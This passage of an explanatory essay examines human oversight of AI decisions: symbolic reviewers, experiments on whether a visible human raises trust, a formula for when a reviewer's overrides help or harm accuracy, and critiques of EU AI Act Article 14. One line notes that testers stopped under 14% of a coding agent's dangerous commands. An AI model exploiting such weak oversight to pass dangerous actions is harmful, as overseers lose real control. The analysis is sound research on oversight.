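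It is also unclear who would end the transition. An employer that benefits from the symbolic recruiter has little reason to announce that he is no longer needed, and candidates can't get used to automation they don't know about. The defence would be stronger if the employer had to set an end date or tell a regulator about the arrangement. EDPS (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, warns against keeping such people for another reason, to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

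Some benefits of a human presence need no deception. Many people think a person should tell a patient that she is dying, even if software made the prognosis. The doctor can sit with her, answer questions and say openly where the prognosis came from. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also imagine a care robot for elderly people that seems human, and perhaps should continue to, because being cared for in a human way has psychological benefits. The comfort might depend on the illusion, at least for patients who can no longer remember that the robot is a machine. This is therefore the strongest case for a lasting mismatch between apparent and actual human involvement, but it concerns company and care more than decisions that a patient might want to contest.

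They struggled to find any case where faux automation would be ideal. Their closest analogies are firing squads, where nobody can tell who fired the fatal shot, and unsigned court opinions. Neither really hides human involvement, because people know that a human is responsible but not which one.

People who agree that a mismatch is bad may still disagree about how to end it. An organisation can end skeuomorphic humanity either by giving its human a real say or by admitting that the system is automated. The ICO offers employers much the same choice. They can make sure that a manager is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or let the software decide and apply the legal safeguards. Giving the manager a real say takes more of the manager's time than admitting the automation, but some candidates may refuse to apply if they know that software decides.

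### Right about the human, wrong about the role

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the four-cell table is a simplification. A human can be more or less in the loop, and some users understand a system better than others. People may also notice that a human is involved but misunderstand what that human does.

Human involvement varied from call to call in Google's Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings. Google said in 2019 that a human began about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. By those figures, a person took part in about 36% of all calls. A restaurant employee who knew that humans sometimes helped still couldn't have told whether one was involved in the call she was answering.

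Suppose the employer truthfully tells the job applicant that a recruiter looks at every application. She correctly believes that a human is involved, but she may be wrong about what he does. She may think that he reads her answers, when he sees only a red label; that he can put her through to an interview, when he can only correct her contact details; or that he looks before the employer decides, when he looks only if someone complains. She could also underestimate his role, and never write to explain a gap in her employment because she assumes he only passes on the software's decision. Similarly, passengers who know that a remote supervisor is watching their vehicle may wrongly assume that this person can brake.

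A researcher who asks only whether people think a human is involved will miss all of these misunderstandings. The applicant would correctly answer yes, but she would also wrongly believe that someone competent had checked her application. A vague notice can even cause this mistake. She may have had no opinion about who would judge her application until the notice led her to picture a recruiter reading her answers. To correct that picture, the employer would have to tell her what the recruiter sees, when he sees it and what he can change.

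## Whether a visible human makes people accept an AI system

Telling applicants that a recruiter looks at every application may change what they think of the decision, even if the employer decides in the same way. Researchers test this by showing people the same decision, advice or report and varying what they say about who produced or checked it. In some experiments, mentioning a human made people more accepting. In others it made little difference, and in one the version with a human supervisor was rated least credible. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared the human with different things.

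### Experiments in which a human helped

Aoki (2021) asked whether people trust AI in public services more when someone assures them that humans are still involved. According to the University of Tokyo's *青木尚美准教授の研究論文が学術誌『Computers in Human Behavior』に掲載されました* (2020), she proposed that the assurance would make a difference and tested this. The paper's title calls the assurance important for public trust.

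Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, measured how much an overseer affects whether people see a decision as legitimate. They recruited Americans through a crowdsourcing site and gave each 30 short descriptions of government decisions: which potholes to fix, how to share out school funds, where to send police patrols, which health services a patient receives, and whom to release on parole. In one survey, 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and in another, 305 rated the same kinds of decision by officials. Every description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. Respondents used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

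| Who decided, and what respondents read about oversight | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program, and the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision | 8.94 |
| Program, and the organisation notifies citizens that a program decides | −3.86 |
| Officials | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.39 |

After adjustment for the other details in the descriptions, an overseer added 11 points compared with a notice. That is modest on a 200-point scale, and about the same as the effect of cutting the program's error rate by ten percentage points. An overseer added about 34 points compared with neither safeguard. But respondents in the condition with neither safeguard read that the organisation did not notify citizens or provide oversight, so part of that gap must be a penalty for secrecy. An experiment with only those two versions would have made the overseer's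 effect look about three times as large.

An overseer's advantage over a notice was largest for decisions where mistakes do the most harm. The advantage was 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funds. The 2-point advantage for potholes was not significant. Waldman and Martin had expected an overseer to help least with the most important decisions.

Respondents gave this credit without any sign that the overseer reduced errors. A program that wrongly denied care to 10% of patients had the same error rate with or without the professional, although some respondents may have assumed that the professional would correct the errors later. Respondents also didn't learn what the professional could see or change. The paper's list of conditions describes a "privacy professional", who might know very little about parole.

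In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) attribute patients' resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a decision that a human healthcare provider made.

In that experiment, a human still made the decision for the patient. NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, instead describes an automated provider that offers a physician's additional input, and it suggests having physicians verify and endorse AI recommendations. A physician who endorses a recommendation may have had little part in it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of patients' acceptance of AI that assists a doctor than of AI whose recommendations a doctor endorses.

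Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied to critics who asked whether resistance to medical AI outweighs everything else. They said they had meant that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that this resistance is one consideration among several. In their data, people preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human.

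### How much the human counts beside cost and accuracy

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested how much human involvement mattered to people compared with other features. In December 2019, they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing permits and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each person compared five pairs for work visas and five for residents' parking permits. The systems varied at random in how much of the decision the algorithm made, how accurate it was, what an application cost, and other features such as the right to appeal.

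For visas, people preferred an administrator making 75% of the decision over the algorithm making all of it. The same was true for parking permits when officials had little discretion. But when the permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion, people preferred to limit the human share to 25%. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* relates this to worries about human bias. Officials with more discretion have more opportunity to favour people they know.

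Human involvement had much smaller effects than cost and accuracy did. The Exeter headline omits this, but the text below it mentions it. The effects were even smaller when people rated fairness on a seven-point scale. A 75% human share raised ratings slightly for visas and did not detectably raise them for parking.

The ranking depends partly on the ranges tested, as it did with the investment returns in Schaap and colleagues' experiments. A visa application could cost £10 or £1,000, and the algorithm could get 20 decisions in 100 wrong or only one. The experiment also can't show how much a human's mere presence matters, because every system had a visible human and respondents chose how much that human decided. Even in the fully automated version, "an administrator processes the application" and the algorithm makes the decision.

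Horvath and colleagues had expected a human to compensate for a system's faults, but found little sign of this. People objected to inaccuracy about as much when the algorithm made only a quarter of the decision as when it made more, although a 20% error rate should matter less in that case. They may have judged each feature separately without working out how the features would combine. The one exception was an expensive parking permit from officials with little discretion, which people rejected less often when a human did most of the work, perhaps because they felt they could see what they were paying for.

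### Adding a human to AI, or AI to a human

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 2,280 participants. Everyone read the same medical advice, attributed to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI or a doctor using AI than when it was attributed to a doctor alone, and they were less willing to follow it. Ratings of comprehensibility hardly differed, according to the University of Würzburg's *Little Trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (2024).

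A poster by Reis and colleagues reports regression coefficients of about 0.13 or more for the significant differences in the second study, and at most 0.03 for the one difference that was not significant. It doesn't give the length of the rating scale, so the coefficients show that the penalty is reliable but not whether it is large.

The poster concludes that the bias against AI persists even when physicians supervise it, but In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, cites the study as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. Supporting the magazine's claim would require comparing a doctor using AI with AI alone, but the statistics on the poster compare each of these only with the doctor alone. They show that advice loses credibility when people learn that their doctor used AI, but not whether AI advice gains credibility when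 people learn that a doctor was involved.

Both conclusions could be true. Suppose people rate advice at 70 out of 100 when it comes from a doctor, 60 from a doctor using AI, and 50 from AI alone. A researcher who compares the doctor using AI with AI alone would find that adding a doctor raises the rating by 10 points. From the same ratings, a researcher who compares the doctor using AI with the doctor alone would find that adding AI lowers it by 10.

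The relevant comparison depends on what people had before. A clinic whose doctors start using AI to give advice should worry about how much acceptance it will lose, while a company with an AI-only health app wants to know how much it would gain by adding a human.

Other experiments also find that acceptance falls when AI is added to a human's work. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who had money at stake in their answers. Investors adjusted their expectations less in response to an analyst's forecast when the analyst used AI, which the researchers attribute to lower perceived credibility.

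*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) describes a study in which 1,641 people saw news articles, travel descriptions, health posts and jokes, all written by humans but labeled as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. People were more satisfied with content labeled as human-only and thought its creator better qualified, but the labels didn't change how original, trustworthy or well presented they found the content.

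Participants also disagreed about what AI assistance meant. The researchers identified five interpretations, which differed partly in when the human and the AI handed work to each other. "A doctor using AI" could likewise suggest a doctor who looks up a dosage or one who signs whatever a chatbot writes. If people read the label in such different ways, its average rating combines opinions about different uses of AI.

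### The same advice from a banker and from an AI

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that made both comparisons with real customers of a large German savings bank. The researchers, a different team from the one that studied Comet, first trained an AI model to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. Twenty-seven bankers assessed loans before and after seeing the model's risk rating. They had the final say, and their recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases.

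The researchers then invited customers visiting a branch to invest money that the study provided. Each customer considered ten loans, received advice and decided again. Some got the AI's advice, and others got advice from a banker who had worked with the AI. A third group got the banker's advice without learning that AI was involved.

Customers moved closer to advice from a banker working with the AI than to advice from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Advice from a banker who appeared to work alone was not significantly more or less influential than advice from a banker working with the AI. Disclosing the AI therefore did no detectable harm here, unlike in Reis and colleagues' studies. But both groups that knew about the AI also read how accurate its predictions were, which may have offset some distrust. The third group got no accuracy figure for the banker.

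The bankers changed the advice without making it more accurate. Of the ten loans that customers saw, the AI alone and the banker working with it each judged seven correctly. Yang and colleagues report that customers benefited from following the advice more closely, presumably because it was better than their first choices. If the advice had been worse than those choices, their greater trust in the banker would have cost them money.

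### When supervised AI came last

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?*, a 2026 paper in *Psychology and Marketing*, found the opposite of what the bank found. In its first experiment, participants read the same investment report, which the researchers attributed to a human, a "black-box" AI whose workings readers couldn't see, a "glass-box" AI whose workings they could see, or an AI under human supervision. The supervised AI had the lowest credibility, but the labels had only small effects on credibility and none on how people invested.

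| Experiment | Human and AI together, compared with AI alone | Human and AI together, compared with a human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waldman and Martin | More legitimate | More legitimate |
| Reis and colleagues | Not compared on the poster | Less reliable, less empathetic |
| Yang and colleagues | More influential | No significant difference |
| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* | Less credible | Less credible |

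The choice of baseline explains how Reis and colleagues could find a loss when other researchers found a gain, but not why supervision did worse than a black box, or why Waldman and Martin's respondents preferred a program with an overseer to officials.

The information people had may explain part of this. Waldman and Martin's respondents read about programs that were wrong up to half the time, so an overseer had an obvious job to do. Each respondent also rated 30 descriptions, which made it easy to notice whether a program had an overseer. Someone reading a finished investment report can judge the report itself, so she has less need for a label saying that the AI was supervised. The label might even raise a new doubt by suggesting that the AI can't be left alone.

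The humans also had different roles. The bank's customers heard that a banker at their own bank had worked on the advice, whereas "human-supervised AI" could mean that a stranger briefly checks some of the reports each month. Because the labels' effects were small, their order could easily change in another sample.

### What perceived oversight adequacy can explain

The paper's second experiment divided human involvement into five signals that might make a report credible. Perceived oversight adequacy, the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it", was the strongest link between the source and its credibility.

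That belief assumes that the reviewer is competent in the subject, reviewed this particular report, and did so before it reached the reader. The label "human-supervised AI" specifies none of these conditions. If readers care about all three, the two experiments are consistent, because a label can tell readers that a human was involved without persuading them that the human checked the report properly. One could test this by comparing the label with a more specific one, such as "an experienced analyst checked every figure in this report before publication".

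The evidence comes from mediation analysis, so it doesn't show which of the two linked ratings causes the other. Zhang and colleagues' result on perceived control has the same limitation. A reader may, for example, find a report convincing first and then conclude that someone competent must have checked it.

The finding also doesn't show that people respond to the quality of oversight. In the first experiment everyone read the same report, so any difference in credibility came from the label. To test whether people notice good oversight, researchers would have to vary the checking as well. They could have an analyst remove the errors from half the reports and only skim the rest, then tell half the readers of each version that an analyst had checked it. If the label raised credibility equally for corrected and uncorrected reports, readers would be responding to the claim of a check rather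 than its results.

The bank experiment already points that way, since customers followed the banker more even though her involvement had not made the advice more accurate. A company that learns how much the apparent adequacy of oversight matters has a reason to make its checking look competent, but it has a commercial reason to actually check competently only if customers can eventually tell the difference.

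### Why people want a human involved

In-Mind uses the example of a hospital where doctors review treatment plans proposed by an imaginary AI tool called DocBot. Patients may welcome the doctors' involvement for several reasons, each depending on a different aspect of the doctors' role.

| What patients may expect of the doctor | When the expectation is justified |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | The doctor can tell a bad plan from a good one |
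| Considering individual circumstances | The doctor knows things about the patient that DocBot doesn't |
| Empathy | The doctor talks to the patient |
| An explanation | The doctor understands why DocBot proposed the plan |
| A chance to change the decision | The doctor has the authority to change it |
| Someone to hold accountable | The doctor or the hospital answers for mistakes |

A doctor's name at the bottom of a plan can raise all six expectations, even if she only had time to check the dosage. In-Mind warns that this creates unwarranted trust, for instance when patients assume she can explain a result she doesn't understand. Like Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, In-Mind also acknowledges that a purely symbolic human can make a new process feel familiar.

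Some of these wishes can be met without a human. In Longoni and Bonezzi's experiments, describing the AI's care as personalised removed the resistance just as a human decision-maker did. Those patients apparently wanted their care to take account of their circumstances, whether or not a doctor provided it. The right to appeal also made permit systems more acceptable to Horvath and colleagues' respondents. Applicants who want a human mainly so that they can argue their case might accept a good appeals process instead.

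Yang and colleagues give feelings a larger role. They argue that a banker made customers more comfortable with an uncertain decision, and that customers did not expect a banker and an AI to give better advice by combining their strengths. They base this partly on the finding that the banker with AI was no more persuasive than the banker apparently working alone. But customers may simply have believed that bankers give better advice than machines, which is also consistent with that finding. Their online follow-up experiment provides more direct evidence. It linked the banker's influence to emotional trust and found no evidence that beliefs about the quality of the advice explained it.

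This seems to conflict with the finding on perceived oversight adequacy, which also concerns investments, but people can believe that someone competent has checked a report without expecting the report to be more accurate. A customer might think the AI would probably have reached the same answer alone and still feel better because a banker has looked at it.

According to In-Mind, some of these attitudes are likely to change as people get used to AI. Two of the surveys predate ChatGPT. Horvath and colleagues' respondents chose between permit systems in December 2019, and Waldman and Martin published in June 2022. The small label effects in the 2026 paper could mean that people now care less about who or what wrote a report, but the paper's different design could equally explain them. Repeating Waldman and Martin's survey with the same wording would show whether an unnamed professional still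 adds 11 points.

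## Whether human oversight improves results, and whether users can tell

The savings bank's customers gave more weight to advice from a banker working with AI, although her involvement hadn't made the advice more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people chose an algorithm more often when they could correct its predictions, but the predictions got slightly worse.

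### What people did with the chance to make corrections

Sele and Chugunova's 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family background and how many friends weren't going to college. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources' estimates were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected estimates that never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student.

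One group of 108 people had to submit each estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could change it freely. The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and the second chose it 7 percentage points more often. Being able to change the estimates therefore raised acceptance, though most people preferred the model even when they couldn't. The experiment doesn't show how many would have rejected both sources and relied on their own judgement, because that wasn't an option.

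Letting people change the estimates did not improve accuracy. Those who could make changes had money at stake and changed 63% of the estimates, but their average error was 18.0 percentiles, about 3% higher than the 17.4 in the group that couldn't change anything.

Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study did not change estimates more often when the errors were large. They changed 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles out, which made up about a quarter of the total, and 64% of the others. When they changed an estimate with a large error, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3 for the others.

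Participants probably couldn't recognise the large errors, because the model had used the same nine facts that they saw. If a student with an unpromising profile did brilliantly, the model's estimate would be far too low, but anyone reading the profile would expect a low score too. This explains why people didn't correct large errors more than small ones, though not why they corrected them less. The student's maths teacher might have done much better. Sele and Chugunova agree that expertise and extra information could matter, but suspect that experts would have followed the model less closely and been less accurate as a result.

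### Comparing the team with the AI alone

Most research on people working with AI can't show whether the person improves the result, because it compares the pair only with a person working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that also tested the AI alone. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

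The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast clearly because it varied only the task and kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same.

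| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can't spot fake reviews, for example, can't tell when the AI has misjudged one. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it does the job better than their staff.

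Later evidence, from an almost entirely new set of studies with newer AI, shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the latest run, from October, covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer results, because only 171 of the 1,955 included AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

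Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the work may be a better use of people than having them check finished work, although the studies could differ in other ways.

Both analyses measure average performance, so neither rules out that a reviewer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. That benefit would need evidence, and Sele and Chugunova's participants did not show it.

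### When a doctor's review helps

The effect of a review depends on how many mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many correct answers she changes to wrong ones. In an example from In-Mind, an imaginary hospital AI called DocBot diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. If a doctor reviews all 1,000 cases, detects half of the 100 errors, and gives the right diagnosis in 80% of those 50 cases, she corrects 40 mistakes.

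She has now helped 40 patients, but her review improves overall accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 40 (4.4%) of DocBot's 900 correct diagnoses. Accuracy rises to 92.2% if she overrides 2% of them and falls to 85% if she overrides 10%.

In general, let *a* be the share of outputs that the AI gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer detects, *c* the share of detected errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Accuracy after the review is

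a(1 − w) + (1 − a)dc

The first part is the correct outputs she leaves alone, and the second is the errors she puts right. The total is greater than *a* only if

w < dc(1 − a)/a

The limit gets stricter as the AI improves, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. The table uses the same doctor, who corrects 40% of all errors.

| AI's accuracy | Correct outputs she can wrongly override before review does harm |
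|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Catching more errors doesn't help if it comes from overriding more right and wrong answers alike. In-Mind's example assumes that doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. If a doctor ignored DocBot, always used her own diagnosis, and was equally likely to be right whether or not DocBot was, she would correct 80 of its 100 errors, twice as many as the first doctor. But she would also replace 180 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to 80%.

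A reviewer who catches few of an AI's errors can make results worse overall by wrongly overriding even a small share of its correct answers. The professional testers who supervised a coding agent refused under 14% of dangerous commands. A doctor who caught DocBot's errors at that rate, and corrected every one she caught, would make its diagnoses less accurate overall if she wrongly overrode more than 1.5% of the correct ones.

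The formula counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong in medicine. If a doctor's overrides catch missed strokes but sometimes add unnecessary scans, she might reasonably accept several wrong overrides for each correction. If each corrected error mattered ten times as much as each new one, the limit for DocBot would rise from 4.4% to 44%. Weighting errors by severity would also lower the value of a reviewer who mostly corrects trivial errors and misses serious ones.

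A hospital can also raise the limit by sending the doctor only the doubtful cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This method has improved accuracy for some tasks.

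Suppose DocBot refers 200 of its 1,000 patients, including 60 of the 100 it has misdiagnosed. The same doctor can now wrongly override up to 17% of the correct diagnoses she sees before her review does more harm than good. But nobody reviews the other 40 misdiagnoses. As with risk-contingent autonomy, the outcome depends on how well the system identifies the cases that need human review.

### What effective oversight requires

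Sterz and colleagues' main aim is to define effective oversight. They hold that the overseer must meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

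On their account, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. By that reasoning, an employer couldn't fairly blame a reviewer who had no time to read the file.

Sele and Chugunova's participants could change any estimate and were paid for accuracy. Nothing suggests they were too tired or distracted to decide. They seem to have met every condition except epistemic access, and lacking it was enough to keep their corrections from improving accuracy.

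*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task down differently, into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, overseers must get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, as well as a practical intervention that would address the risk. A hospital using this list would ask early on whether the doctor has any information that DocBot doesn't.

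The two papers also define success differently. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues ask whether the overseer has "sufficient" knowledge and power, and they deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different jobs need different amounts. The formula can make the term more precise. If accuracy is the aim, the doctor knows enough when she corrects more misdiagnoses than she introduces.

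Overseers also differ in how much causal power they have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between people who can only stop the machine, people who make the final choice, and people who work with it throughout. If DocBot's doctor can only block a diagnosis, she can prevent a harmful treatment, but *c* in the formula is zero until somebody makes a better diagnosis.

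People can detect errors when they have something to check the output against. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Participants trusted the low scores less and set their own ratings further from them. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, they could see from a strong CV that the score was too low.

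Half of them also got an explanation for each score. People with explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those without, while explanations made little difference to how people used the accurate ones. The effect on inaccurate scores is the opposite of what one would expect, since Sterz and colleagues list explanations among the things that should improve people's knowledge.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself, which seems to contradict this. But that gain is relative to people working alone. An explanation that persuades people to follow a mostly correct AI will improve their results even if it makes them worse at spotting its errors.

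Whether reviewers see a system's output before or after forming their own judgement may also matter. In Catalonia, prison staff see a risk assessment from a system called RisCanvi and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions prove right. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all assessments and the second only the positive ones. Still, staff can easily adopt the system's judgement when they don't have to record their own first. Sterz and colleagues mention the alternative of showing reviewers the output only after they have decided.

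Reviewers who see one case at a time can't detect some problems. If DocBot starts to miss a disease in older patients, each doctor may see only one odd result. Gaube and colleagues therefore want further layers of oversight, with people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained. A hospital could benefit from this even if its doctors' individual corrections produced no net improvement.

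### What a patient can see

A patient sees only one diagnosis and perhaps one doctor, not these calculations, so she has to guess whether the check was any good.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) describe the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness. People can't observe actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as accuracy figures or the system's outputs. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) explains that this inference can fail if the system doesn't provide relevant cues, or if users miss or misread them. Users may also rely on cues such as interface design, which can strongly affect their impression but has little to do with quality.

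The model is about AI systems, but it also fits a patient judging a doctor's check. The table applies the model to Sterz and colleagues' four conditions.

| Condition | What the doctor needs | What the patient might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to replace DocBot's diagnosis | A diagnosis that changes after the review |
| Epistemic access | The scan, the patient's history and the skill to judge them | Her title, her questions, how well she explains the result |
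| Self-control | Time and attention | A rushed appointment, if there is one |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to find errors more than to finish the list | Very little |

Causal power, here the doctor's ability to change a diagnosis, is the easiest to see, but only when she uses it. To a patient, a doctor who has carefully confirmed a diagnosis looks the same as one who wasn't allowed to change it. Even a visible change is hard to interpret. In the example where the doctor wrongly overrides 2% of correct diagnoses, she makes 40 changes for the better and 18 for the worse, and patients can't tell at the time which kind they received.

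Users can infer a reviewer's training from her title, but not whether she spent eight seconds or eight minutes on the scan. Her presence is the easiest cue to notice, and it doesn't show whether her oversight is good. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns designers about prominent cues like this, which affect trust without reflecting what makes a system trustworthy.

Only the hospital could provide the most useful cue, by testing its doctors with planted errors and publishing both how many they corrected and how many correct diagnoses they overturned.

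Overseers may not be able to judge their own work either. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could change the estimates were more confident in their final predictions than those who couldn't (48 versus 41 out of 100), but slightly less accurate. They had received no feedback, so they may have had only their own activity to judge by. Many real reviewers also get no feedback, such as recruiters, who never find out how well the applicants they rejected would have done.

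The evidence that users can't tell whether human oversight improves results is still indirect. Hunsicker and colleagues show that people can sometimes recognise a bad output, which is useful to a patient who knows her own symptoms, but they didn't test whether people can tell when an overseer is doing a poor job.

### Trust that the overseer hasn't earned

Langer, Baum and Laux argue in In-Mind that the mere presence of a human can create unwarranted trust. They ask readers to compare two hospitals, AutoMedica, which uses DocBot's treatment plans as they are, and BetterTogether, where doctors review the plans first. Most people would presumably prefer BetterTogether. But a doctor's approval doesn't make a plan more accurate, and if the doctors rarely improve on DocBot's plans, patients trust the hospital more because of a review that makes little difference to their care. The review then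 helps the AI spread without making it much safer.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a human's presence can create unwarranted trust, though how often this happens is unknown. A human's presence raised trust in some experiments but not in others, and people probably can't see how much the human contributes because they lack good cues.

Whether false reassurance from a doctor's signature harms the patient depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose she would have refused DocBot and seen a doctor working alone, who is right 80% of the time. If the signature persuades her to accept DocBot's diagnosis instead, her chance of a correct diagnosis rises to 90%, even though her reason for accepting it is false. But if the signature stops her from asking for a second opinion, she is worse off. Laux (2023) argues more generally in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight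 of artificial intelligence* that trust based on ineffective oversight may harm people's interests.

Human oversight may be valuable for more than catching errors, because a doctor can also explain the diagnosis, answer for it and reconsider it if the patient objects. Langer and his co-authors accept this, and criticise the law for concentrating on risk and neglecting these other roles. These roles could make a doctor worth having even if the doctor never improved DocBot's accuracy.

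This is a good reply only if the doctor understands the diagnosis and can change it. The benefits may also require a different arrangement. An appeal, for example, requires a doctor to be available afterwards, which costs the hospital less than having one review every case.

She may also do better than a routine reviewer, because a patient who objects often brings information that DocBot didn't have. Laux calls people who correct decisions afterwards second-degree overseers, unlike those who can influence the first decision. Appeals can't replace other checks, though, since a patient who doesn't know her diagnosis is wrong has no reason to complain.

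Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which gives officials and the public a false sense of security. Accountability then shifts from those who bought and built the system to the person operating it.

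His clearest case is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the way the police had used it. The police chief blamed a bad investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Both held the people using the software responsible, but the decision to use such a system escaped scrutiny.

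Green also describes a ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court that let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one sentence on the grounds that it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may only support sentences that judges would have given anyway. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the court needs to know whether the score is any good.

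The first flaw Green identifies is better supported than the second, though he reports an exception, a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. For the second, he relies on individual cases, which show that an oversight rule can make a bad system seem legitimate but not how often this happens. His remedy would help with either flaw. It would require a public agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

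### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

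Laux lists what the overseer must be able to do under the European Commission's original proposal, and the final law keeps these abilities in substance:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it

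These abilities correspond mainly to causal power and epistemic access. The law does less to ensure that the overseer will use them well. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine, so making overseers aware of the bias may not help much.

Article 14 also sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss or how many correct outputs they may make wrong. The European Parliament wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase risks or harm performance, but the final text omits it. Langer, Baum and Laux call the law's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

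Organisations don't have to comply yet because in June the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The oversight duties for stand-alone systems are unchanged, according to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) considers the reform mostly cosmetic and says it only gives the EU more time.

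Regulators could use that time to decide how an organisation should prove that its oversight is effective. Patients and job applicants might still not benefit, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show them the proof.

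## Passengers' trust when the human attendant leaves the vehicle

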